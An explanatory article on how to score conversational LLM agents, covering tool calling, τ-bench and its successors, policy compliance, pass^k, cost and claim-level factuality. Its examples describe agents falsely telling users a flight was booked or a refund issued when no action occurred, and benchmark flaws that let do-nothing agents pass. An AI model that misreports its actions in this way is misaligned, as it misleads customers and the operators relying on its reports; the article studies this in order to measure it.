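# Measuring response quality in conversational agents built on language models

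## What is scored when a language model both talks and acts

A conversational agent is software that uses a language model to talk with a user and can also act on the user's behalf. In customer service, for example, it may look up an order, change a booking, issue a refund or transfer the customer to a human employee.

Response quality is the quality of what the agent tells the user: whether the reply is true, answers the question, and has a suitable tone. For a chatbot, which can only produce text, this was almost all there was to measure. An agent that also acts can write a flawless reply but leave the customer's booking unchanged, or make the right change but describe it wrongly. Evaluators therefore have to decide how much the reply should count and what to check it against. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic engineers, distinguishes conversational agents from coding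 and research agents because the quality of the interaction is itself part of what an evaluator has to judge.

### How a conversational agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. It acts through tool calling, which OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* breaks into five steps. For example, a customer might ask a shop to send a pending order to a new address.

1. The shop's application sends the model the customer's message, together with a description of each available tool: its name, its purpose and the inputs it takes. The application also sends the policy, the written rules that the shop wants the agent to follow.
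2. The model returns a tool call, which is a structured request to software. Here it is a read call, a request to fetch the order.
3. The application runs the code that performs the lookup. The model never touches the database itself.
4. The application sends the result back to the model: the order has not shipped, and the old address is on file.
5. The model either writes a reply or makes another call. In this case it makes a write call, a request to change the address. The application carries out the change and returns a confirmation or an error, and the model then writes the reply that the customer sees.

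The model learns about this order only from the customer and tool results. The log keeps both, so a grader can later compare the reply with the data behind it. But the model outputs a sentence such as "I've changed your address" separately from the write call that changes the address, and nothing in the loop forces the two to agree.

### Reading, writing and communicating

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, a study of whether agents follow proper procedure, divide everything an agent does into reading, writing and communicating. The last of these covers all messages to the user. Their formal version is short. Let E(t) be the state of the outside world at step t, comprising both the stored records and temporary facts such as whether the customer has logged in. If the agent makes a write call W(t), the next state is

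E(t+1) = T(E(t), W(t)),

where T stands for whatever the software does in answer to the call. Read calls and messages leave E as it was. They change only what the agent and the user know.

The division is useful because each kind of action can fail differently. A read call can expose private data or open a record that the agent had no authority to see. A write call can break the policy and may be hard to reverse. A message can state something that the agent's data do not support. An auditor who checks only one kind of action will miss failures in the others, such as a leak of personal details or a forbidden refund.

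Software developers have begun to record part of this distinction in their tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, lets a developer label whether a tool changes its environment, whether the change destroys anything, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside parties. The first three labels mostly help an application decide whether to ask for confirmation before running a call.

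Escalation, in which the agent hands a conversation to a human, doesn't fit neatly into the division between talking and acting. The agent usually escalates through a tool call, but that call may not change any booking or payment, so a check of the customer's records alone could easily miss it.

### The message, the trajectory and the end state

After a conversation, a grader can examine the message, which is what the agent told the user; the trajectory, which is the full log of messages, tool calls and tool results in order; and the end state, which is what the records contain when the conversation is over. Anthropic illustrates the difference between the log and the records with an agent that ends by telling the customer that a flight is booked. The outcome, in Anthropic's usage, is whether a reservation exists in the database.

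The documentation for Microsoft's *Agent evaluators*, a set of ready-made scoring tools, includes a sample conversation that shows, apparently by accident, how a good reply can misreport what the agent did. A user asks for a flight to Paris next Monday. The agent calls a search tool, which returns flight AF123 at 9:00 AM, and then tells the user that it has booked the flight. The log contains no booking call. The reply is relevant, specific and polite, and it gives the correct flight number and time. An evaluator would have to check the trajectory to see that the agent made no booking, and the end state to confirm whether a reservation exists.

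The end state does not show how the agent reached it. An agent that correctly guesses a customer's eligibility leaves the same records as one that looked it up. *MANTRA* (2026), which ran six models five times each on a benchmark of 285 tasks, found that weaker models tend to make a write call before any read call. But Anthropic found that tests requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls are too brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. Neither the calls nor the records show what the customer now believes, so the message still needs to be scored.

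In practice evaluators score the messages, the log and the final records together. The same guide outlines a test in which a frustrated customer wants a refund. A language model grades the messages for empathy, clear explanation and agreement with the policy that the agent retrieved. Software searches the log for an identity check, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation, all within ten turns. The test also checks whether the final records show a resolved ticket and a processed refund.

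### From chatbot qualities to agent qualities

Dialogue systems have been scored on what they get done since at least 1997. That year, *PARADISE*, a framework for spoken dialogue systems such as telephone timetable services, rated systems on both task success and the time and effort the dialogue took. According to *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a later review, the framework fits a weighted sum of such measures to user-reported satisfaction, so that designers can predict satisfaction from the log.

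Open-ended chatbots had no task to complete, so evaluators scored the text of their replies. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Google's developers scored their Meena chatbot on whether each reply made sense in context and was specific to it. In *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020), Finch and Choi reviewed 20 recent papers and found 21 differently named qualities, 11 of which appeared in only one paper. They merged these into eight: grammaticality, relevance, informativeness, emotional understanding, engagingness, consistency, proactivity and overall quality. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) settled on five: readability, relevance, consistency, informativeness and naturalness.

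Neither list includes factual correctness. Finch and Choi set it aside as a niche quality, relevant only to systems that aim to convey true information. That choice was defensible for small talk, but it is much harder to defend when the reply tells a customer how large their refund will be.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations*, reviewed nearly 250 sources to arrange the dimensions that apply to agents. They separate what to evaluate from how to evaluate it. Under "what" they place four areas:

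- the end-to-end experience, which includes task completion, the pattern of the interaction, user satisfaction and safety;
- actions and tool use, from single calls to long chains of them;
- memory, within one turn, across a conversation and between conversations;
- planning, meaning how the agent breaks a request into steps and adjusts them.

They also include "action hallucination" under tool use. This is when an agent invokes a tool that does not exist or misreads what a tool returned. They consider it worse than an inaccurate sentence because it is a functional failure that can trigger unintended actions. They divide the "how" category mainly into methods that compare the agent's output with answers prepared by people and methods that need no such answers, such as scoring by another language model. Comparing output with prepared answers gives precise scores but penalises correct responses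 that nobody thought to write down.

The survey organizes its dimensions by the parts of an agent, which suits a developer who wants to know what to repair but works less well for assessing replies. The false booking of flight AF123, for example, is a failure of task completion, tool use and user experience at once, and the taxonomy has no single category for the mismatch between what the agent said and what it did. For replies, it is more practical to sort the dimensions by the evidence a grader needs.

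| Response-level dimension | Question for the grader | Evidence needed besides the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Do the data and rules in the reply match the tool results and the policy? | Tool results, policy |
| Hallucination before the reply | Did the agent invent a tool, an input or a fact along the way? | Trajectory |
| Claims about actions | Did the agent do what it reports, and can its promises hold? | Trajectory, end state, policy |
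| Relevance, completeness and user effort | Did the user get an answer to everything asked, without needless work? | The user's messages |
| Tone and empathy | Does the wording suit the user's situation? | The user's messages |
| Escalation | Did the agent hand over when it should have, and say so? | Policy, trajectory |

Data faithfulness means that the data the agent reports match the data its tools returned. Policy faithfulness means that what the agent says about the rules matches the written policy. Policy compliance means that the agent's actions obey that policy. An agent that explains a rule correctly and then breaks it is faithful to the policy but not compliant with it. A false success occurs when the agent tells the user that a task is done but the records show that it is not.

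### Rubrics, judges and the statistics that check them

A rubric is a written list of criteria for a grader, such as "the agent explained the resolution clearly". The grader may be a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model that an evaluator prompts to score another model's output. *A Survey on Multi-Turn Interaction Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) traces LLM judging to work from 2023 in which GPT-4 replaced human raters in scoring conversations and picking the better of two. GPT-4's verdicts correlated strongly with human ones, and the method became standard. The information a judge receives matters as much as the judge's ability. Microsoft's evaluators for task completion accept either the text of a reply alone or the full log with tool calls, and no judge could tell from the text alone that flight AF123 was never booked.

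To find out whether a judge agrees with people, or people with each other, evaluators often report Cohen's kappa. Raw agreement flatters raters when one verdict is much commoner than the other, and kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the share of cases on which two raters agree. P(E) is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Suppose two raters each pass 90 of 100 replies and agree on 84 of them. They would agree on 82 by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82), so kappa is 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11, which is barely better than chance.

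In the Meena evaluation, reported in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, raters agreed more often on whether a reply was specific (81%) than on whether it made sense (77%). But Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of kappa, was lower for specificity (0.40) than for sensibleness (0.54).

Precision and recall describe how well a grader finds faults. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real faults, and recall is the share of real faults that the grader flags. Suppose 20 of 200 replies contain a false statement, and a grader flags 25 replies, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 15/25, or 60%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. Its accuracy is 92.5%, only 2.5 percentage points higher than if it had flagged nothing.

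Precision and recall also apply to tool calls. In Microsoft's *Taming Complexity* (2025), engineers checked their business chatbot's calls against a list of expected calls. Recall fell when the agent left out an expected call, and precision fell when it added an unexpected one. Their headline "reliability" score averages recall for tool names and recall for tool inputs but leaves out precision. An agent that made every expected call correctly and then issued a second, unwanted refund would still get a perfect score.

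Many judges and detectors give a score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a reply counts as faulty. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the share of sound replies wrongly flagged. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. If two faulty replies score 0.9 and 0.4 and three sound ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the faulty reply has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

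A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. If one reply in a hundred is faulty, a detector that catches 90% of faulty replies and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones will raise about eleven false alarms for every true one.

### An invented example: the cancelled flight

In an invented case, a customer booked a flight three days ago for 14 May, paying $420 for the ticket and $35 for a checked bag. The customer now writes to the airline's conversational agent, asking to cancel because of a death in the family.

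The agent's instructions include the airline's policy, which has three relevant rules. More than 24 hours after booking, only a human may approve a refund. The airline never refunds bag fees. Refunds take seven days to arrive.

The agent makes one read call and receives the booking, which includes the flight date, the purchase date and the two payments. It makes no write call and does not transfer the conversation to a human. It then replies that it is very sorry for the customer's loss, that the flight on 14 May is cancelled, and that $455 will arrive within three days. The customer thanks the agent and leaves. The booking is still active in the airline's records, with no refund under way and no request waiting for staff.

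## Measures of what the agent does: end state, policy compliance, repeatability and cost

The most direct way to find out what an agent did is to check the records after the conversation ends. τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, made this the usual test for conversational agents. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark at Sierra, which builds such agents. Sierra's researchers have since extended it as τ²-bench and τ³-bench, and several outside groups have audited it.

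### How τ-bench scores a conversation

In each task the agent talks to a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer. The simulated user has private instructions giving it an identity, a goal and some preferences, which it reveals as the conversation goes on. The agent has a written policy and a set of tools for reading and changing a database. In the airline domain the database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent has six read tools and six write tools. The retail domain is similar, with orders and products in place of flights.

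When the conversation ends, software makes two checks. It compares the database with a target, which is what the database would contain if the agent had made the correct write calls. It also searches the agent's messages for any information that the task required the agent to pass on, such as a total price. This second check is a substring match, so the exact characters have to appear somewhere in what the agent wrote. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the score is their product:

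r = r(database) × r(information)

An agent that makes the right change but leaves out the price therefore fails.

The method needs no LLM judge, and the order in which the agent looked things up doesn't matter. But the information check is crude, because a reply that contains the required price passes even if everything else in it is false.

### τ²-bench: more criteria, and a customer who acts

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, kept both checks and added three criteria. The author of a task chooses which of them count.

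- A status assertion tests one condition in the final records, such as whether the customer's phone has service.
- A natural-language assertion describes something that should have happened in the conversation, for example that the agent diagnosed the cause of the problem. An LLM judge decides whether it did.
- Action matching looks in the trajectory for every tool call in the reference solution.

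Action matching is the strictest of these. It fails an agent that reached the right result through different actions, a brittleness that Anthropic's engineers warned about. A status assertion passes the agent if the final records meet the condition, whatever actions it took.

Barres and colleagues used only status assertions in their new telecom domain, where the customer has a faulty phone. The agent can enable roaming on the company's side, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. A simulated user plays the customer, with 15 read tools and 15 write tools for the phone, and uses them when the agent asks. If the agent's instructions are unclear, the phone stays offline and the task fails, so the end state partly measures the quality of what the agent says. To isolate the effect of communication, the researchers also ran models with all the tools under the agent's control and no user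 to talk to. Success rates were about 20 percentage points lower when the agent had to guide a user.

A program generated the telecom tasks by combining building blocks. Each block has a function that creates a fault, one or more tool calls that repair it, and an assertion that tests the repair. The program produced 2,285 tasks, from which the researchers sampled 114. It also confirmed that each task remains unsolved until every repair is in place. An agent that does nothing therefore cannot pass a telecom task, although it can pass some airline tasks.

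### What the end state cannot show

In the cancelled-flight case, the agent passes a check of the bookings table because it was right not to change the booking. A target that included a table of requests waiting for staff would have caught the missing handover. Requiring the agent to mention the seven-day wait would have caught part of its false reply. Both checks depend on the task author thinking of them in advance.

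Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested a trivial agent that returns empty responses. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o, then a leading model, passed 35% of the airline tasks. An empty response can pass because some tasks are deliberately impossible. If a customer asks to change a non-refundable ticket, for instance, the right response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. A second trivial agent, which output all the data, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks.

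Zhu and colleagues hold that a sound benchmark needs task validity, meaning that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested, and outcome validity, meaning that a positive result indicates success. When the do-nothing agent passes without knowing any ticket rules, the benchmark lacks task validity. Under their checklist, a benchmark that compares records should accept every state a successful agent could reach, check the records that should not have changed, and require a change too complex to make by accident.

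The problem was still there in late 2026. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tested the scorer on 146 airline and banking tasks. For each task, they built variants of the reference solution whose correctness they knew. A "near-miss" lacked one step or had one slightly wrong input, so it should fail. An "equivalent" added something harmless, such as an extra read call, so it should pass. They also included a run that did nothing.

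On 89 tasks the scorer judged every variant correctly. On another 33 it rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near-miss, and on average it caught only 53% of a task's near-misses. The remaining 24 were all airline tasks in which the reference solution changes nothing in the database. On 23 of those, nothing else counted towards the score, and the empty run received full marks. Airline and banking tasks can include natural-language assertions, but these never count towards the score. An agent that refused every request would therefore pass those 23 tasks, 46% of the 50 in the airline domain, without reading any records.

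When the right action is to do nothing, the end state can show at most that the agent did no harm. Evaluators need the messages and the trajectory to tell whether it found the right rule, explained it correctly and told the customer what to do next. Measures of the reply are therefore most needed in these conversations.

### Faulty tasks, and scores that leave out failures

Agents can fail other tasks without doing anything wrong. Princeton's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, contradictions with the policy and ambiguous descriptions. The Princeton researchers base their main results on the other 26.

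Sierra corrected many tasks in τ³-bench, which it released in March 2026. The changes fixed wrong expected actions, removed ambiguities and tightened the scoring criteria. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement, many of the corrections came from outside the company, mainly from an audit at Amazon, with some from Anthropic.

*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) adapted the benchmark for Japanese, found more errors, and repaired six of the 50 airline tasks and 12 of the 114 retail tasks. In one task, the customer wanted a flight of three hours or less including layovers, but the answer key contained a journey of seven and a half hours. In others, the customer had several payment cards and no stated preference, so an agent passed only if it happened to pick the card in the answer key. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the six repaired airline tasks rose from 27.8% to 77.8%. This increase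 probably understates the effect of the repairs, because the repaired tasks were in Japanese, and the model scored about ten points lower in Japanese than in English on the airline tasks that needed no changes. Several weaker models scored lower on the repaired tasks than on the originals.

To find these errors, Yano and colleagues ran one model three times on every task and looked mainly at tasks it failed at least twice. This is a good way to find tasks that are too strict, but it would not find tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

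Yano and colleagues also found a flaw in how τ-bench averages results. When an agent returned an empty response or a malformed tool call, the software treated this as a technical fault and retried up to three times. If the fault persisted, it dropped the trial from the average, so weak models' scores excluded their worst failures. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, ended 75 of its 150 airline trials with an empty response and still scored 93.3%. When they counted such trials as failures, it scored 28.7%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the two ways of counting differed by at most 3.2 points in any domain. A published τ-bench score for a small model therefore means little unless the publisher also reports how many trials the average left out.

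### What τ³-bench added, and where models stand

Besides the repairs, τ³-bench added a banking domain and a voice version. The text version now has 375 tasks in four domains, according to Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* listing.

On the three older domains, the strongest models are approaching the limit of what the tests can measure. Yano and colleagues ran these models on the English tasks, before their own task repairs but with the corrected averaging:

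| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3% | 81.3% | 85.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 87.3% | 80.7% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7% | 88.9% | 98.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 80.0% | 82.5% | 88.9% |

An agent that solved every valid airline task and failed the six faulty ones would score 88%. The differences among the top three models in that column are therefore almost no evidence of which agent is better.

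Banking is much harder. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) replaced the short policy with 698 documents on products, procedures and internal rules. The agent has to search them for the rules that apply, and it can use 51 of its tools only after finding the documents that describe them. The average task requires information from 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. At launch, GPT-5.2 had the best result, 25.5%. When the researchers gave models exactly the documents they needed, the best score was still just 39.7%, so poor searching explains only part of the difficulty. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page reports the firm's own test runs, and at the beginning of December 2026 Qwen3.8 Max led with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%.

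The voice version, *τ-Voice*, reuses the 278 airline, retail and telecom tasks, so its results are comparable with those of text agents. GPT-5 passed 85% of the tasks by text, while voice agents passed 31–51% with clean audio and 26–38% with background noise and varied accents. Many failures began at the identity check, where one misheard letter in a name or confirmation code is enough to stop the agent from finding the customer's record.

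### Policy compliance

Comparing end states partly measures policy compliance. If the agent issues a forbidden refund, the refund appears in the database and the task fails. Shi and colleagues describe a banking task in which the agent files a dispute over a payment and the system replies that the dispute is under review. The customer then claims that the bank has approved it and asks for the money. Many agents paid without checking, and the unearned credit appears in the final records.

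Procedural rules may require the agent to verify the customer's identity, or to get explicit consent before charging a card. Skipping either step leaves no trace in the end state. Yao and colleagues acknowledged from the start that an agent can get a passing score despite breaching policy. To find such breaches, an evaluator has to check the trajectory against each rule, using software where the rule is precise and an LLM judge where it isn't.

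The result also depends on whether the evaluator reports the share of applicable rules that the agent obeyed or the share of conversations in which it broke none. If eight rules apply in every conversation and the agent breaks one each time, the first figure is 87.5% and the second is zero. The second is usually more informative for an operator that has to answer for each breach.

Princeton scores compliance separately from task success on its cleaned set of 26 airline tasks. In *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the agents with the most successes mostly have high compliance too, but the two rankings differ. One agent passed 72.3% of its trials with a compliance score of 0.86 out of 1, while another passed 59.2% with a score of 0.92, so an operator choosing between these two by task success alone would pick the less compliant one.

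Some departures from the expected procedure do more damage than others. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the Amazon work behind many of the task repairs, used logistic regression to estimate how each departure changes the odds of success. Each additional deviation in a write call cut the odds by up to 92% in the airline domain and up to 96% in retail. For an agent with an 80% chance of success, or odds of four to one, a 92% cut leaves a chance of about 24%. These results are a good reason to put confirmations and extra checks before write calls. They are weaker evidence that read calls are harmless, because τ-bench defines success mainly by the final records, which only write calls can change. An agent that opened a stranger's account and then completed the task would count as a success.

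### Repeatability: pass^k and pass@k

An agent can handle the same request correctly one time and wrongly the next, because language models usually generate text with some randomness and customers phrase the same request differently. An average success rate does not show whether an agent always fails on a few kinds of request or occasionally fails on all of them.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k ("pass hat k") for this purpose. It is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k independent attempts. The better-known pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate them, an evaluator runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. With C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k trials out of n, the estimates are

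pass^k = average over tasks of C(c,k) / C(n,k)

pass@k = average over tasks of 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four trials of one task. Four trials form six pairs, and both trials succeed in three of those pairs, so pass^2 is 3/6 = 0.5. By the same method, pass^1 is 0.75, pass^3 is 0.25 and pass^4 is 0. The agent's pass@2 is 1, because every pair contains at least one success.

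Squaring the observed success rate is simpler and gives 0.5625, but with few trials it overestimates repeatability. If the true chance of success is p, the squared rate over n trials has an expected value of p² + p(1−p)/n, whereas the intended quantity is p². Counting pairs removes the excess. The definition of pass^k is also easy to get wrong. In summarising the original benchmark, Barres and colleagues describe it as the fraction of k runs that succeed, which in this example would be 0.75 instead of 0.

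The right measure depends on what happens to a failed attempt. pass@k suits work such as programming, where someone can generate several versions, test them and keep the best. pass^k is better for a company that handles the same request thousands of times, because each customer gets one conversation, and an agent that fails on the first attempt may already have cancelled the wrong flight.

Pass^4 is calculated for each task and then averaged over tasks, so two agents that each succeed in half of all trials can have different scores. If the first always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass^4 is 0.5. If the second has an even chance on every task, its pass^4 is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. The first is far easier to deploy, since the operator can find out which requests it handles and send the others to staff.

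Real agents lie between these two extremes. The best pass^4 that Shi and colleagues recorded in banking was 13.4%, or 13 of the 97 tasks. It came from a version of GPT-5.2 with a pass^1 of 24.7%. If the model had had the same 24.7% chance of solving every task, its pass^4 would have been about 0.4%. Much of its success therefore came from a small group of tasks that it solved every time.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench for this kind of measurement and describes its database check as deterministic. Because the grader adds no randomness, verdicts that differ between runs must result from differences in the conversation. The agent may not be responsible for these differences, since a simulated user that departs from its instructions in a single trial can also lower pass^k. A stable score is also not necessarily a good one. Zhu and colleagues' do-nothing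 agent behaves identically every time, so its airline score is 38% for any k.

### Cost

Cost is usually measured by the number of turns, tool calls and tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), along with time and money per task. Shi and colleagues group several of these under "solution efficiency", the ability to reach a correct and compliant outcome with little time, few tool calls and little backtracking. In their banking tests, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly the same success rate when they searched the documents through a command line, but GPT-5.2 used about 1.7 times as many tokens, ran 2.3 times as many commands and took about nine times as long. Success rate doesn't capture these differences, though a customer waiting for a reply would notice the delay. The times also depend on how fast each provider's servers were running, so token and call counts are easier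 to compare between studies.

Cost per task can mislead when success rates differ, because the operator also pays for failed attempts. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on the 50 original airline tasks and reported the total cost for each. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54% for $180.49, or about $6.70 per solved task. GPT-5 passed 30% for $52.78, or about $3.50 per solved task, and DeepSeek V3 passed 18% for $10.73, or about $1.20. These prices are out of date, and the tasks include the faulty ones, but the same calculation still applies. Cost per solved task leaves out the cost of repairing failures, and DeepSeek V3 would have left 41 of the 50 customers with a problem for someone else to fix.

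The leaderboard's page, *TAU-bench Airline*, adds that its costs ignore the caching discount providers give when a model rereads the same text. Agents reread the policy and the whole conversation at every step, so the real bill could be well below the stated one. Artificial Analysis lists cached input separately in its banking costs.

Computing is often the smaller expense. An agent can also make customers happy by giving away money. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, a study from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, object that a bare success rate rewards needless compensation and drawn-out conversations. They call such outcomes "false successes", which is a different use of the term from an agent's untrue claim to have finished a task. Their remedy is to train the agent for the highest service quality it can reach within a budget:

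maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ δ

J_R is the expected reward, which combines a simulated customer's satisfaction with scores for each turn. J_C is the average cost of decisions such as compensation, and δ is the limit on that average. During training, a penalty on costly decisions grows while J_C is above δ and shrinks when J_C falls below it. An evaluator can apply the same idea without training by setting a compensation budget and comparing only the agents that stay within it.

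## Factual accuracy: checking what the agent tells the user

Checks of the end state, policy compliance and cost cover very little of what the agent tells the customer. τ-bench's search for required information covers only the few facts that a task's author listed. To check the other statements, a grader first has to decide what to compare them with.

### The world, the tool results and the policy

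In the ordinary sense, a statement is accurate if it is true of the world. Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*, partly use this standard when they define hallucination as plausible content that is inconsistent with real-world facts or user instructions. This standard works well for questions about history or science. But a customer-service agent talks mostly about one customer's booking and one company's rules, which a grader can rarely check against the world directly. The grader can instead check data faithfulness against the tool results and policy faithfulness against the written policy, both of which are on file.

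A statement can match the agent's data without being true, or the reverse. Suppose the airline has delayed a 9:00 flight to 11:00, but its database still lists 9:00. An agent that tells the customer 9:00 is faithful to its data but wrong. If it guesses 11:00 instead, it gives the correct time but contradicts its data. Policies go out of date too. If a new law obliges airlines to refund bag fees, an agent that quotes the old rule is faithful to the policy but misinforms the customer.

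The difference between a faithful reply and a true one affects what needs fixing. When a reply is faithful but false, the error is in the database or the policy document, and a better model won't fix it. *SimXAI* (2026), which describes a conversational layer for tools that explain other models' predictions, makes the same distinction. It defines "response-to-tool faithfulness" as the extent to which the reply preserves what the tool returned without adding unsupported claims. Someone still has to check separately whether the tool's explanation is correct.

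Faithfulness also differs from correctness. *Orbit AI* (2026) scores the two separately in its tests of agents that answer questions about company documents. An agent that finds no evidence and says so is faithful, but its reply is incorrect if the question was answerable. A reply that contains both the expected answer and an invented detail is correct but unfaithful.

Some graders only partly separate errors about data from errors about policy. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for evaluating voice agents, has an LLM judge look for several kinds of faithfulness failure. One is misrepresenting a tool result, which includes wrong values, missing caveats and arithmetic errors. Another is violating policies, which includes stating a rule incorrectly, skipping an identity check and making an irreversible change without the required confirmation. This second category mixes policy faithfulness (stating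 the rules correctly) with policy compliance (following them), so an operator who sees only the total cannot tell whether the agent misinformed customers or broke the rules.

### Checking a reply claim by claim

A reply usually contains several statements, and some may be true while others are false. Claim-level checking scores them one at a time:

1. Split the reply into claims, each a short statement containing one piece of information.
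2. Find the evidence that bears on each claim.
3. Label the claim supported, contradicted or unsupported. "Unsupported" here means that the evidence neither confirms nor denies it.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the total.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave the method its best-known form. For a reply y with a set of claims A and a knowledge source C, the score is

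f(y) = (number of claims in A that C supports) / (number of claims in A)

A model's FActScore is the fraction of individual facts in a response that a chosen source supports, averaged over the prompts the model answers. Min and colleagues measured support by a chosen source instead of truth in general because sources conflict and the right one depends on what the reader trusts.

In the FActScore study (Min et al., 2023), three systems wrote biographies of 183 people, and paid annotators checked every claim against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 42.5% of the claims from InstructGPT, 58.3% from ChatGPT, and 71.5% from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Scoring whole sentences would have been too coarse, since about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Accuracy was lower for rarer people and towards the end of a biography. Human checking cost $4 per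 biography, so the paper also introduces an automatic version, in which a language model splits the text into claims and checks each one against retrieved passages. Its estimates came within 2% of the human scores.

The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) followed in 2024. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE uses a language model with Google Search, so it can check claims against more current information than a fixed copy of Wikipedia contains. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia to save money and compared the results with SAFE's. The correlation was 0.93 for the number of supported claims but only 0.82 for the number of unsupported claims, which is usually what an evaluator wants to know.

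In 2026 evaluators still use the same arithmetic, but often with different evidence. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about AI policy, used a software package called RAGAS, in which a language model extracts the claims from an answer and calculates what percentage follow from the documents the system retrieved. This method is easy to run on new questions because it needs no prepared answers, but the system may have retrieved the wrong documents. In the banking tests by Shi and colleagues, where the rules fill about 700 linked documents, an agent could find the rules for the wrong type of account, summarise them perfectly and get full marks for faithfulness. To measure policy faithfulness, the grader needs the rule that applies, whether or not the agent found it.

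*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) applies the formula to the evidence an agent gathered during its run. It also lists choices that a grader's designer has to make first, including how to split the reply, how much rounding to allow, whether several pieces of evidence can together support a claim, and how to treat unresolved claims. Its example is a statement that an account exceeded a limit. To check this, the grader needs the account's value, the limit, and the units and dates of both. A grader that only matched names and numbers would accept the statement even if the account was below the limit.

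Fixed rules are cheaper and always give the same result for the same reply. *Orbit AI* checks replies against the retrieved evidence, a list of expected values and a list of forbidden values. It describes the result as a proxy because the checks do not assess the meaning of every statement.

### The cancelled-flight reply

In the invented case of the bereaved customer, the agent replied that the flight on 14 May was cancelled and that $455 would arrive within three days. The claim that the flight is cancelled concerns an action, and needs a different check. That leaves three claims about data and rules. The verdict on them depends on what the grader receives:

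| Claim | Tool results only | Tool results and policy |
|---|---|---|
| The flight is on 14 May | Supported | Supported |
| The refund is $455 | Apparently supported: $420 + $35 | Contradicted: the airline never refunds bag fees |
| The money arrives within three days | Unsupported | Contradicted: refunds take seven days |
| Supported share | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The amount is the hardest to judge. It is the correct sum of two figures the tool returned, so a grader without the policy would probably pass it. A grader with only the policy could not judge it, because only the booking shows that $35 of the total was a bag fee.

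A score of one third also depends on how much else the agent wrote. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, keeps its assumption that all claims have equal weight. If the agent had also correctly restated the customer's name, the flight number, the two airports, the purchase date and the ticket price, it would have scored seven out of nine, or 78%. The customer would still expect $35 too much, four days too early. For customer service, it is therefore better to report both the share of supported claims and the share of replies with at least one serious error.

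### Why precision alone rewards saying little

The supported share measures precision, so it penalises false claims but not missing ones. If the agent had replied only that the flight was on 14 May, it would have scored 100% without answering the customer's request. A reply with no checkable claims gives zero divided by zero. *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends reporting such cases separately instead of giving them a perfect score.

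Min and colleagues acknowledged that a model can raise its FActScore by declining to answer or by stating fewer facts. In their tests, ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies and InstructGPT 0.5%, and the average score excluded these refusals. Counting each refusal as zero would have lowered ChatGPT's score from 58.3% to 50.0% and barely changed InstructGPT's.

The researchers behind SAFE tried to correct for this with a score called F1@K, which combines precision with a form of recall. If a reply has S supported claims and N unsupported ones, then

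precision P = S / (S + N)

recall R = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

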